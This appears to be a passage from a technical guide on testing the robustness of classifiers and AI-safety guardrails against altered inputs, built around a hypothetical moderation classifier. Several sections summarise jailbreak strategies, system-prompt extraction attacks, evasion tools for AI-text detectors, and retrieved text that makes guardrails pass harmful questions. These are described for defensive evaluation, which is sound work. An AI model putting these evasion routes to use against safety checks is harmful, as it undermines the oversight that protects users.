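| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter (rain or mud on the lens) |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

The rule prohibits 15 particular operations, but a researcher can obey it and still train on images that look almost the same as the ones those operations produce. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, demonstrate this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each of several types of transformation, they trained a network on images made by overlaying randomly transformed copies of a photograph. They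 then tested all the networks on motion blur, which none had been trained on. Networks trained on geometric changes did much better than one trained on clean photographs, while networks trained on color changes did no better. The geometric changes helped because several slightly shifted copies of a photograph look like motion blur when overlaid.

The validation operations have a similar weakness. Speckle noise is close to the three kinds of noise in the test, so a version picked for its results on speckle noise will tend to do well on those too. Mintun and colleagues conclude that the validation operations are too similar to the test operations to show how well a network handles unfamiliar ones.

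### Measuring the distance between operations

To find out how much similarity matters, they needed a way to measure it. Their method has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary image classifier with only the default alterations, and use the activations in its last hidden layer as a list of numbers that describes an image.
2. Compute this list for an image before and after an operation, and subtract one from the other.
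3. Average the differences over many images.

If *h*(*x*) is the list for image *x*, the description of an operation *t* is

F(*t*) = E<sub>x</sub> [ *h*(*t*(*x*)) − *h*(*x*) ]

Two operations are similar if the straight-line distance between their descriptions is small.

A training program usually alters images at random, so it produces thousands of different alterations. Mintun and colleagues found that the distance between the average description of these alterations and that of a test operation predicts errors badly. They trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise. As the share of impulse noise in training fell, the distance grew steadily, but the error stayed low until almost no impulse noise was left. They attribute this to networks' ability to memorize rare examples.

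They therefore use only the closest training alteration. If *p*<sub>a</sub> is the distribution of training alterations, *A* a sample drawn from it and *p*<sub>c</sub> the distribution of a test operation, the minimal sample distance is

d<sub>MSD</sub>(*p*<sub>a</sub>, *p*<sub>c</sub>) = min<sub>a∈A</sub> ‖ F(*a*) − E<sub>c∼p<sub>c</sub></sub>[F(*c*)] ‖

One close match makes the minimal sample distance small, however different the other training alterations are. Suppose two numbers describe an operation, the test operation averages (3, 1), and training produced three alterations at (0, 4), (3, 2) and (−3, 0). Their distances from the test operation are 4.2, 1.0 and 6.1, so the minimal sample distance is 1.0. The average of the three alterations is (0, 2), which is 3.2 from the test operation.

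The researchers took nine common transformations, five geometric and four affecting color, and formed all 512 possible subsets. For each subset, they measured the distance to each of the 15 operations of CIFAR-10-C, the small-image version of ImageNet-C, and the error of a network trained with that subset. They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between distance and error, which is 1 if both rank the subsets in the same order. The correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 operations and highest, at 0.90, for impulse noise. Using a different network to describe the images gave similar results.

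The measure failed for pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27). Mintun and colleagues suggest that brightness varies so much between photographs that the network's description doesn't capture it well.

AugMix, a training method that layers chains of ordinary transformations, normally produces about five million different alterations during training. In a further experiment, the researchers restricted it to the alterations closest to the test operations, and about 100 of these were enough to beat the full method on CIFAR-10-C. A team therefore can't dismiss an overlap in operations just because it affects a small part of the training data.

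### A benchmark of unfamiliar operations

If training methods succeed on ImageNet-C partly because they resemble it, they should do worse on operations unlike those in ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new operations, each in ten severities, and built 100,000 candidate sets of ten operations. A baseline network's average error on each set had to be within 1% of its error on ImageNet-C. Without that condition, a search for distant operations would probably have picked the most destructive ones. The researchers measured each set's distance from ImageNet-C and kept the ten operations that contributed most to the distance, including checkerboards, sparkles and the ripples of light refracted through water. They fixed this procedure before looking at any training method's results.

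The baseline network got 58.1% of ImageNet-C wrong and 57.7% of the new set. The table shows how many percentage points each training method took off those error rates:

| Training method | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on the new set |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 11.5 | 6.7 |
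| DeepAugment with AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian adds square patches of noise to the training images. ImageNet-C contains three kinds of noise, and its frosted-glass blur also behaves like noise because it shuffles pixels at random. Patch Gaussian did as well as AugMix on ImageNet-C, but on the new set it kept about an eighth of its gain, while AugMix kept 60%.

Every method still beat the baseline, so part of the progress on ImageNet-C was real. The figures for ANT and the two versions of DeepAugment are more approximate than the rest because those networks had already been trained with different settings.

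The researchers tested five networks whose robustness doesn't come mainly from altered training images. The networks' error rates changed by between −3.4 and +1.1 points from ImageNet-C to the new set, with no consistent rise. Unfamiliar operations are therefore a better explanation than the new set being harder for all robust networks.

The distance measure did not predict every result. All seven methods reduced errors on "blue sample noise", even though the measure had placed it far from ImageNet-C. That operation is much like impulse noise, except that it adds dark pixels instead of bright ones. Stylized-ImageNet, which repaints photographs in the style of paintings, resembles none of the test operations but still lost two thirds of its gain on the new set.

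The results also depend heavily on which ten operations are in the set. Without two of them, blue sample noise and checkerboards, AutoAugment would have an error rate of 57.3% and Patch Gaussian 57.2%, barely better than the baseline's 57.4%.

### Operations are the sample

The error rates of these old image networks are now mainly of historical interest, but the lesson about sample size still applies. Mintun and colleagues compare the alterations used in training to a training set and ImageNet-C's operations to a test set. By that comparison, ImageNet-C has only 15 test items, even though it contains many thousands of pictures.

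The company's suite alters messages with ten operations. The margin calculated earlier for the true-positive rate, ±1.2 points after correcting for the fifty variants of each message (the design effect), applies only to new messages altered by the same ten operations. To draw any conclusion about other operations, the company has to measure how much the detection rate varies between operations.

Suppose the ten detection rates have a standard deviation of 12 points. If the operations are a random sample of some larger collection and the rates are roughly normal, the 95% interval for the average over that collection is

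±2.26 × 12 / √10 = ±9 points

where 2.26 is the value from the *t* distribution for a sample of ten. The interval for a single new operation is

±2.26 × 12 × √(1 + 1/10) = ±28 points

A larger number of operations narrows the interval for the average but does much less for a single new operation:

| Operations in the suite | Average over similar operations | One new operation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | ±15 | ±36 |
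| 10 | ±9 | ±28 |
| 20 | ±6 | ±26 |
| 40 | ±4 | ±25 |

Both assumptions are doubtful. The company's average is 94%, and no rate can exceed 100%, so a standard deviation of 12 points means that at least one operation did very badly. Nine operations at 98% and one at 60% would produce almost exactly these figures, and those rates are far from normally distributed. In that case, the company can use a simpler argument. If the new operation is generally similar to the other ten, each of the eleven is equally likely to be the worst, so the new operation has a one in eleven chance of doing worse than 60%.

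The assumption of random sampling is harder to defend. Engineers tend to choose operations they have heard of and can easily program, while an attacker looks for ones they have missed. A classifier that copes with typing errors will probably cope with dropped vowels too, so the ten operations in the suite may represent only four or five independent ideas.

The variation can be much larger than 12 points. With Llama 2 as the language model, the MTK detector tested by Tehabsim and colleagues caught between 3% and 96% of the prompts from each of the 12 attacks, with an average of 57% and a standard deviation of 31 points. The margin of error around that average is about ±3 points if only the prompts are treated as a random sample, but about ±20 if the attacks are. Even ±20 is too narrow, because three of the 12 attacks are versions of a single attack. Tehabsim and colleagues note that their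 own intervals don't cover attack strategies outside the test.

### Familiar attacks in tests of text classifiers

Much recent work on detectors of AI-written text still tests them on attacks that were in their training data. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) trains a detector on 398,834 machine texts from RAID, spread across the collection's attacks and subject areas, and also uses RAID as its main test of robustness. The detector's RAID score can show how well it handles new texts under those attacks, but not how well it would handle a new attack.

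Cleaning up text before classification can have the same effect as training. The detector in *MELD* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) first replaces look-alike letters, removes invisible characters and collapses extra spaces, so two of RAID's attacks have no effect on it. This strength will hold for any text altered in those ways. In a test on four chat models absent from its training data, the detector caught 99.7% of the machine texts at a false-positive rate of 1%. But the researchers modeled the attacks in that test on RAID's, so the result is better evidence about new chat models than about new attacks. Li and colleagues distinguish formatting changes, where the clean-up guarantees the same score, from changes of wording, where the detector relies on what it learned in training.

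That distinction matters because protection against one type of change may not extend to the other. *Modeling the Attack* (2025) reports that training detectors on attacked texts gave some protection against low-level noise but failed against attacks that preserve the meaning. *Fight Poison with Poison* (Duan, Zhou and Li, 2026) reports a similar result for detectors with few training examples. Earlier detectors trained against attacks fell almost to chance when a program rewrote machine texts to sound more human. The paper's own detector held up much better, but it had been trained on rewrites of this kind, so the attack was much closer to its training data.

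### Studies that hold out attacks

A few studies of text classifiers do leave a type of attack out of training. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, sorted jailbreak prompts by strategy, removed one strategy at a time, trained a classifier on the rest and tested it on the missing one. With an ordinary random split, the classifier missed 1.7% of jailbreaks. With a whole strategy held out, the results were:

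| Strategy held out | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|
| Telling the model that it is a superior model | 0% |
| Claiming administrator ("sudo") access | 0% |
| Asking the model to simulate a jailbreak | 4% |
| Asking the model to play a character | 4% |
| Making an ethical appeal | 8% |

The top three strategies all involve claiming some special privilege for the user or the model. When Hawkins and colleagues held out one of them, the other two stayed in the training data, which they think explains the low miss rates. No other strategy closely resembled the ethical appeal, which had the highest miss rate. This fits the findings on images, but the evidence is limited. Only five strategies had enough examples to test, and the researchers had labeled just ten ethical appeals by hand. Other classifiers, a little over 80% accurate, assigned the remaining strategy labels, so some prompts of the held-out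 type probably stayed in the training data.

*DAMAGE* (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025) studied "humanizers", commercial tools that rewrite machine text to get it past detectors. The researchers work for Pangram Labs, which sells a detector. They sorted 19 humanizers and paraphrasing tools into three tiers by the quality of their output. At a false-positive rate of 5%, a detector trained on humanized text from only the best tier caught 98.3% of humanized essays, one trained on all three tiers caught 98.9%, and one trained on no humanized text caught 95.7%. Leaving out two tiers made little difference, but all of these tools do much the same thing to a text. The experiment therefore shows that a detector can generalize within a family of operations, but not whether it can generalize to a different family.

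Holding out an attack doesn't always lower the score. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests a detector of attempts to extract a language model's hidden instructions. The researchers held out each of four attack families in turn from training and validation, and the detector still caught an average of 99.98% of the held-out attacks, with no false alarms. The detector may have generalized, since all four families pursue the same goal and could leave similar traces. But the harmless prompts for training and testing came from a single pool, so a detector that had learned to recognize that pool could get the same result by flagging everything else. A fair test also needs harmless prompts from outside that pool.

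### How to hold out a family

The company can run this kind of test on its own classifier.

1. **List the operations that shaped the classifier.** The list should include random alterations during training, attacks in public datasets, failures that engineers added to the training data, and any clean-up before classification.
2. **Group the operations by their effect.** Names can mislead, as frosted-glass blur shows. One practical check is to train a small classifier on a single operation and see which others it also handles better. Those belong in the same family.
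3. **Remove one whole family.** The engineers take it out of the training data, the clean-up step and the data they use to choose versions and set the threshold. They must then retrain from a starting point that never included it, not from the weights of an earlier version.
4. **Test on the missing family, using new base messages.** The engineers also run a classifier trained on every family on the same altered messages. The difference between the two scores is the benefit of having met the family before, and a difference in difficulty can't explain it because the messages are identical.
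5. **Repeat for each family.**
6. **Keep one more family for the end.** If the engineers use these rounds to choose a training method, they need a final test on operations that played no part in any of them.

The company's ten operations might form four families, with these results:

| Family | Accuracy when trained on all families | Accuracy when trained without this one |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling: typing errors, dropped vowels | 92% | 87% |
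| Characters and layout: look-alike letters, invisible characters, extra spaces, random capitals | 97% | 74% |
| Wording: synonym swaps, paraphrase, translation and back | 90% | 85% |
| Added text: an innocuous sentence in front | 93% | 90% |
| Average | 93% | 84% |

The average of 84% is the company's best estimate of how its classifier would do on an unfamiliar family. With only four families, the 95% interval is about ±11 points, under the same assumptions as before. The estimate may be a little too low because the finished classifier will train on all four families instead of three, but it may also be too high because the company's own engineers thought of all four.

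The results for each family are more useful for deciding what to do next. Of all the families, characters and layout had the highest score when the classifier had trained on it and the lowest when it had not. The engineers can protect the classifier against the four operations on their list, but they should expect it to perform poorly on similar tricks that aren't on the list, such as letters printed upside down or words split by punctuation.

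## How the choice of operations, severities and metrics shapes the result

Even a suite that shares no messages, sources or operations with the training data can give a misleading score. Choices about what to include and how to summarise the results can move the score by several points without any change to the classifier.

### Which operations count

Suppose the company breaks down its 95% by operation. Accuracy is 97% on eight of the ten operations, 88% on machine paraphrase and 86% on translation into another language and back. Broken down by severity, from mildest to strongest, it is 99, 98, 97, 94 and 87%. The same classifier could then have any of these scores:

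| Contents of the suite | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| The ten operations plus reversed words | 91% |
| The ten operations | 95% |
| The ten operations with two extra, milder severities | 96% |
| The ten operations without the strongest severity | 97% |
| Eight operations, without paraphrase and translation | 97% |

The first row restores reversal, which the engineers dropped because the classifier nearly always missed reversed threats. The classifier presumably passed the reversed harmless messages, so its accuracy on that operation would be about 50%. The third row assumes 99% accuracy at both extra severities. The engineers may have a decent reason for each choice, and a check for overlap would not flag any of them.

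A plain mean also gives every operation equal weight, as if people used them all equally often. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023), a comparison of defended image classifiers, instead defines average error by weighting each attack by how often the attacker chooses it. If half of the altered messages on the company's platform were paraphrased or translated, the expected accuracy would be 92% instead of 95%. It would probably keep falling, because people trying to get a message past the classifier will repeat whatever worked last time.

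### Altering one class or both

Most robustness tests of AI-text detectors alter the machine texts and leave the human texts alone. But human writers also run grammar checkers, reformat documents and paste in text that contains invisible characters. Shill and Nandi therefore applied every operation to both classes. If *S* is the detector's score, *H* and *M* are unaltered human and machine texts, and *H*<sub>a</sub> and *M*<sub>a</sub> are the same texts after operation *a*, the two ways of testing are

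one-sided AUROC = P( S(*M*<sub>a</sub>) > S(*H*) )

two-sided AUROC = P( S(*M*<sub>a</sub>) > S(*H*<sub>a</sub>) )

One study tested nine detectors on eleven operations in the RAID collection and seven in DetectRL, for a total of 162 pairs of detector and operation. Altering only the machine texts raised AUROC in 39 pairs, significantly in 31. Altering both the machine and the human texts raised it significantly in no pair and lowered it significantly in 93.

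One of the detectors scores a text by its average log-likelihood, which measures how well a language model can predict each successive piece of the text. Machine text tends to be more predictable than human text. On unaltered texts from RAID, this detector had an AUROC of 0.752. Inserting invisible characters into only the machine texts raised the AUROC to 0.996, so an operation meant to hide machine text seemed to make it almost perfectly detectable. When the human texts had invisible characters too, the AUROC was 0.576, only a little better than chance.

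With the threshold set to flag 1% of unaltered human texts, the detector flagged 95% of the altered machine texts and 98% of the altered human ones. It was separating altered from unaltered text, regardless of who or what wrote it. Shill and Nandi measure how far an alteration moves scores in units of the gap between the average human and machine scores before any alteration. In their example, invisible characters moved human texts up by 2.3 units and machine texts by 1.4. If the human average starts at 0 and the machine average at 1, they end at 2.3 and 2.4, so the gap shrinks by 90%.

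Other pairs show the same pattern:

| Detector and operation | AUROC, nothing altered | AUROC, machine text altered | AUROC, both altered | Altered human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood, invisible characters | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 98% |
| Binoculars, invisible characters | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 62% |
| Lastde, look-alike letters | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 71% |
| RADAR, translation and back | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 37% |
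| Binoculars, synonym swaps | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.80 | under 1% |

A detector that does better on unaltered text can do much worse when the text is altered. Shill and Nandi ran the detector Fast-DetectGPT with two different language models. The larger model raised the detector's AUROC on unaltered texts from 0.828 to 0.854, but with that model the detector flagged 99.9% of human texts containing invisible characters, compared with 2% with the smaller model.

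The last row shows that a one-sided test can also exaggerate a weakness. Synonym swaps lower the scores of both classes, so Binoculars still ranks most altered machine texts above most altered human texts. But the share of machine texts it caught at a fixed threshold fell from 74% to 30%. Few honest writers replace a fifth of their words with synonyms, so the one-sided comparison is arguably more realistic for this operation, and the two-sided comparison for invisible characters, which can get into a document by accident.

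Real traffic mixes altered and unaltered text from both classes. The company can allow for this by reporting the share of messages flagged, at one threshold, in each of four groups: unaltered harmful, altered harmful, unaltered harmless and altered harmless. It can then work out the result for any mixture of the four.

Tests of safety classifiers often don't measure how often the classifier flags safe items that have been altered in the same way as the harmful ones. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested five guardrails on altered versions of harmful items that all five had caught in their original form. The attacks got 93% of these past Granite Guardian 5B but only 20% past WildGuard. The attacks used only unsafe examples, so a guardrail that flagged anything with strange text appended to it would have had a perfect result.

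Some of WildGuard's resistance to attacks on content from messaging and posting platforms may just be a tendency to flag content. The benchmark has roughly equal numbers of safe and unsafe items, so the false-positive rate can be estimated from the published recall and F1 score. For unattacked content from these platforms, WildGuard's rate is about 39%, against 22 to 25% for the other four guardrails. In finance its false-positive rate is only about 1% and attacks still rarely succeeded, which looks much better. However, that rate might not hold if the safe texts were altered, since the log-likelihood detector also had a false-positive rate of 1% until the human texts were altered.

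### Keeping one threshold for every condition

A tester can alter both classes and still miss the false alarms by choosing a new threshold for each operation. Suppose one operation raises the score of every message by 0.2, up to a maximum of 1. The company's threshold is 0.5, at which the classifier flags 96% of unaltered harmful messages and 3% of unaltered harmless ones. Suppose also that 30% of the harmless messages originally scored 0.3 or more, as did 98% of the harmful ones. After the operation, all of these score at least 0.5:

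| Threshold for the altered messages | Harmful, flagged | Harmless, flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, as deployed | 98% | 30% |
| 0.7, refitted to the altered messages | 96% | 3% |

The refitted threshold of 0.7 gives the same rates as before the operation, so the tester would report that the operation has no effect. On the platform, where the threshold is still 0.5, the classifier would wrongly flag three in ten harmless writers whose messages had undergone the operation. The company can't switch to 0.7 for only these messages, because it doesn't know which ones they are, and switching for all messages would let through unaltered threats that score between 0.5 and 0.7.

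For each attack, DetectRL sets a new threshold that maximises Youden's J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. Other testers fix the false-positive rate at 1% in each condition, which hides any increase in false positives because the reported rate is 1% by construction. Refitting the log-likelihood detector's threshold this way on altered human texts would have given a false-positive rate of 1% instead of 98%, and the harm would have appeared only as a lower detection rate.

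Two-sided AUROC can also miss a rise in false positives. In the company's example, adding 0.2 to every score raised the false-positive rate tenfold, but it would not change the AUROC (apart from ties at the maximum) because the ranking stays the same. One-sided AUROC can even rise while detection falls, as it did for Binoculars on paraphrased text. Invisible characters also raised the AUROC of RADAR, a detector trained against a paraphrasing program, from 0.87 to 0.96, but cut the share of machine texts it caught from 24% to zero.

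False-positive rates at a fixed threshold show the effect of editing only if the threshold suits the unedited texts. In *Style as a Confound* (2026), a study of academic writing by non-native English speakers, several detectors flagged more than 99% of the human texts before any editing, so their false-positive rates had almost no room to rise. For a detector based on entropy, another measure of predictability, heavy editing raised the rate only from 99.6% to 99.8%, although the scores shifted by 0.7 standard deviations. A reader who saw only the rates would conclude that editing hardly affects this detector.

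### Length, generator and surrounding text

The operations in a suite are usually things that somebody might do to evade a classifier. Ordinary differences between inputs can matter more.

Text length is one choice that affects the result. When Shill and Nandi cut texts to 50 words, the share of machine texts that Fast-DetectGPT caught fell from 72% to 32%, with no increase in false positives. RADAR seemed to improve, from 24% to 74%, but it also flagged 61% of the 50-word human texts. Binoculars was stable at every length. A suite made of full-length essays would not show these effects, which matter for a platform that handles short messages.

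Which model wrote the text matters even more. Binoculars had an AUROC of 1.000 on text from one ChatGPT configuration and 0.430 on text from MPT, an older open model, when MPT chose its words partly at random. That difference of 0.570 is about three times the 0.181 that Binoculars lost under the worst attack. For eight of the nine detectors, the gap between the easiest and hardest generators was larger than the loss from the worst attack.

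The mix of generators therefore determines much of the score. If the human texts stay the same, the AUROC on a mixture is the weighted average of the AUROCs for its parts. Binoculars would score 0.94 on a test with 90% ChatGPT text and 10% MPT text, and 0.72 on an even split. Shill and Nandi's collections date from 2024, so the figures for current generators will differ, but a developer can still raise the score by choosing generators whose text is easier to detect.

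The text surrounding a question can change a guardrail's decision. Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, which retrieves documents related to a user's question and adds them to the prompt. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects five guardrails: three versions of Meta's Llama Guard and two general-purpose GPT-oss models from OpenAI given a safety-classification prompt. The study added five harmless Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful questions, so the correct label stayed the same.

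The guardrails changed their decisions on 3 to 24% of the questions, averaging 10.9%. On average, 72% of the changes were from "unsafe" to "safe", so the guardrails passed harmful questions they had caught before. A single passage was enough to cause much of the effect. Guardrails that check a chatbot's answers changed their decisions in 5 to 15% of cases.

She and colleagues also tested 1,569 harmless questions. The guardrails changed their decisions on about 14% of them, but only a third of those changes were for the worse. About 70% of the changes in both groups were towards "safe", so the passages would appear to make guardrails worse in a test of only harmful questions and better in a test of only harmless ones. The harmless questions came from collections designed to look harmful, which gave the guardrails many false alarms to correct. The improvement would probably be smaller with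 ordinary questions.

Two attempted fixes did little. Asking GPT-oss-120B to reason longer before classifying a question reduced the changes by about half a point. Prompting the guardrails to ignore the retrieved passages reduced the changes for three of the five, but it increased the share of changes that were for the worse for four of the five.

### What a severity label means

A severity scale normally ranks the strengths of a single operation. Its levels aren't matched in difficulty across operations, so a mild version of one may be harder than a severe version of another. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures, using 42 operations at three severities each and seven that are either on or off, such as turning the picture upside down. Averaged over nine models, a strong change in brightness lowered accuracy on one set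 of questions by 1.6 points, while the mildest level of frosted-glass blur lowered it by 8.1.

Turning the picture upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 operations at their highest severity. Some of that loss may come from questions about position, whose correct answers can change when the picture is turned. Even so, a suite described as "all high severity" may be easier than one described as "all low severity".

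A higher severity level can be easier than a lower one, even within one operation. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested AI agents that call outside programs, and scored the strength of each alteration before running any agent. An automated check rejected any set of alterations whose scores did not increase from light to medium to heavy. Average success fell from 98% without alterations to 87%, 72% and 49% at the three levels, but for some types of alteration it did not fall steadily. An outright error message, which counted as heavy, could be easier for the agents to recognise than an outdated or incomplete result.

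The mix of severities also affects comparisons between models. *RobustCLEVR* (2023), a benchmark for models that pick out the objects in a picture, first drew all severities equally often and then drew mostly mild ones with an occasional strong one. Under the second mix, scores generally rose for changes to the brightness curve but fell for lens distortion and motion blur, and the differences between models changed too. According to *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024), covering only part of the severity range can bias the estimate of robustness. With the full range, the gap between human and machine vision was larger than earlier tests had found, especially for blur.

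The company's simplest remedy is to plot accuracy against severity for each operation. Adding milder levels then extends the curve to the left without raising the rest of it. The engineers can also set the levels by human performance, for example at the strengths where readers still understand 99, 95 and 90% of the messages. These levels would be roughly comparable, at least across operations that make text hard to read. Invisible characters don't change how the text looks, so they would need a different scale.

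### Whether the correct label survives

A strong enough operation destroys what the classifier is supposed to recognise. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses ImageNet-C, leaves out the highest of ImageNet-C's five severities because the damage often hides the object. Zheng, Wu and Chang checked for this problem in alterations that removed evidence from a program's output. A person examined 20 cases at each severity and could recover at least part of the answer in all 20 light cases, 14 medium ones and 7 heavy ones. They conclude that agents' failures on the altered output are not simply the result of impossible tasks. That is fair for the light cases, but 13 of the 20 heavy ones had no answer that an agent could have recovered.

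Changing a single word in a text can reverse its correct label. *TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacks on text classifiers, includes a film review in which an attack replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic". This made the review positive, so a classifier that changed its answer was right, but the suite would count the change as a successful attack.

Many apparent successes against a classifier can come from edits that change the correct label. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people tried to change a classifier's decisions by changing words in the texts, and succeeded about half the time. Other people then judged the sentiment of the altered texts, and found that only 58% of the successful ones had kept their original sentiment. So only about 29% of all attempts changed the classifier's decision while preserving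 the text's sentiment.

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) calls an altered text valid if it keeps the class label of the original, and tests this by comparing how accurately people label the altered and original texts. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) recommends asking people whether the change preserves the meaning rather than whether the two texts are "similar", because people may call two sentences similar when they differ by only a few words, even if those words change the meaning. The company can ask a simpler question, whether the altered message violates its policy.

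The reviewers should see a random sample of all the altered messages, without knowing what the classifier decided. If they review just the errors, the score can only rise, because they can excuse some errors but will never find the messages that the classifier got credit for flagging even though garbling had left them no longer threats.

For detectors of AI-written text, preserving a text's meaning doesn't guarantee that its label stays correct, because the label depends on who wrote it. If a program paraphrases a person's entire essay, the meaning may stay the same, but many teachers would no longer call the essay human-written. Binoculars flagged 14% of the human texts that Shill and Nandi had paraphrased by machine, and it is debatable how many of those were false alarms. Their results for invisible characters don't have this problem, because inserting such characters doesn't change who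 wrote the text.

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) used AI to lightly edit the abstracts of academic papers. The detector Pangram flagged 80% of the edited abstracts from 2023 to 2025 and 64% of those from 2013 to 2015, while GPTZero flagged 49% and 38%. The paper treats these flags as a proxy for false positives because people wrote the original abstracts. A university that permits AI editing would also consider them errors, but one that forbids it might consider them correct. Any report of a detector's false-positive rate on edited text therefore needs to state which edits still count as human writing.

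### The mean and the worst case

Even when the items are sound, the choice of summary can decide which classifier looks more robust. An early paper on ImageNet-C, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), adds up a network's error rates *E* over the five severities *s* of an operation *c* and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network:

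CE<sub>c</sub> = Σ<sub>s</sub> *E*<sub>s,c</sub> (network) / Σ<sub>s</sub> *E*<sub>s,c</sub> (AlexNet)

The final score averages results over 15 operations. Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps the hardest operations from dominating that average. The paper also defines a relative version of the score, which counts only the errors an operation adds to those on clean images. On this measure, robustness seemed to have declined from AlexNet to ResNet, a newer and much more accurate network.

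Accuracy on altered messages and the accuracy lost to alterations measure different things. Suppose the company's old classifier gets 90% on plain messages and 80% on altered ones, and the new one gets 96% and 84%. The new classifier is more accurate on altered messages, but it loses 12 points to the alterations instead of 10. The platform's users should prefer the new one. An engineer who wants to know whether training made the classifier less sensitive to alterations should look at the loss, which has grown.

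Averages can also obscure large losses that occur in only a few settings. For Molmo2-8B, one of the models that Saxena and colleagues tested, the average loss over all 133 settings works out at about 2 points, but the loss in the worst setting was 33.9. InternVL3.5-4B had a larger average loss, about 3.5 points, but a smaller worst loss, 30.5. The two measures therefore rank the models differently, although the difference in the worst case could be chance, since the test had only 869 questions.

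The contrast was sharper in Dai and colleagues' comparison of 16 defended image classifiers, which used nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Average robustness had improved, but in the worst case all 16 classifiers did worse than random guessing. Talluri (2026) reported in *AUTO-ART* a gap of 23.5 points between the average and worst-case robustness of leading image classifiers. That figure comes from one independent researcher's own testing tool and needs confirmation.

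"Worst case" can mean several things. On the company's suite, the summaries might be:

| Summary | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mean over all 50,000 altered messages | 95% |
| Worst operation, averaged over its severities | 86% |
| Worst operation at its worst severity | 64% |
| Base messages labelled correctly in all fifty variants | 60% |

The last figure can never be higher than the one above it, since a message that fails at the worst severity has already failed. It is the most relevant of the four for harmful messages if an attacker can try all fifty variants and needs only one to get through. It is much too harsh for harmless messages, because an innocent writer sends a message once and isn't looking for a version the classifier will flag. It therefore makes sense for the company to report the worst case for missed threats and, for false alarms, an average weighted by how often each alteration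 happens in practice.

Worst-case scores can mislead for two further reasons. First, one invalid setting, such as a severity at which nobody can read the message, can determine the result, whereas it would barely affect a mean. Second, the lowest of several scores tends to be too low by chance. If ten operations all had a true accuracy of 95% and the engineers tested each on 100 independent messages, the lowest score would average about 92%. The engineers should retest the worst operation on new messages before they publish its score.

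## Building a held-out test and commissioning an external one

The rest of the company's robustness claim must also be tested on new messages, because the engineers used the existing suite throughout development. Before they start work on the next version, the company can set material aside for a held-out test. Once that version is finished, it can also hire outsiders to run their own test.

### Stating the claim

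A test needs a claim that its result could contradict. "The classifier is robust" is too vague. The company might instead claim that, for English-language messages sent through its platform and at the threshold in use, the classifier flags at least 90% of harmful messages that senders have altered to avoid detection and at most 2% of altered harmless ones.

The claim has to specify the inputs because error rates vary so much between them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested classifiers that stop Anthropic's language model Claude from giving out information about chemical weapons. The classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of ordinary traffic and by 3.4 points on users' chemistry questions. The same classifiers wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very difficult science problems.

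Engineers can study the platform's logs to find out what inputs to expect. Google suggests building test sets from product logs, handwritten queries and queries written by a language model, with a range of lengths, tones and topics. But the harmful messages that moderators know about are mostly ones that the old classifier flagged or a user reported, so people should also label a random sample of the messages that were neither flagged nor reported.

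### Setting material aside before development

The company should divide its material by source, by family of operations and by date.

Dividing by source means reserving everything from at least one source for the held-out test. If the company gets messages from two forums, user reports, a contractor and a public dataset, it might reserve one of the forums. It could also hire a second contractor whose writers have never worked on the training data.

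For the reasons given earlier, the company reserves a whole family of operations. Someone outside the engineering team should choose the family and write the operations, because engineers can't forget tricks they thought of themselves.

Splitting the messages by date is the best protection against copying. If the engineers use only messages sent before April and the test uses messages sent from July to September, nothing in the test existed when the training data were collected. The underlying language model can't have seen the test messages either, provided its training ended before July. Later messages also show how senders have changed their habits. These messages don't exist when development starts, so at that point the company can only set the rule for collecting them and name the person who will do it.

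Messages that are new in both source and date are scarce. Suppose the company will have 12,000 harmful messages by the end of September, with a fifth from the reserved source and a quarter from the reserved months. If source and date are unrelated, only 600 messages are new in both respects. The engineers can train on 7,200 and must hold out the other 4,800, of which 4,200 are new in just one respect. Those 4,200 can later help the engineers work out whether a poor result came from the unfamiliar source or from the passage of time.

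### Fixing the threshold, metric and pass mark

Before anyone scores the classifier, the company writes down the threshold, the metric and the passing result. Suppose the test has 600 harmful and 1,000 harmless messages, each altered once. To support the claim with 95% confidence, the classifier must flag at least 553 of the harmful messages (92.2%) and at most 12 of the harmless ones (1.2%). Both limits are stricter than the claim to allow for chance.

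The company should also check how likely a good classifier is to fail:

| True share of harmful messages flagged | Chance of flagging at least 553 of 600 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4% |
| 92% | 48% |
| 94% | 97% |

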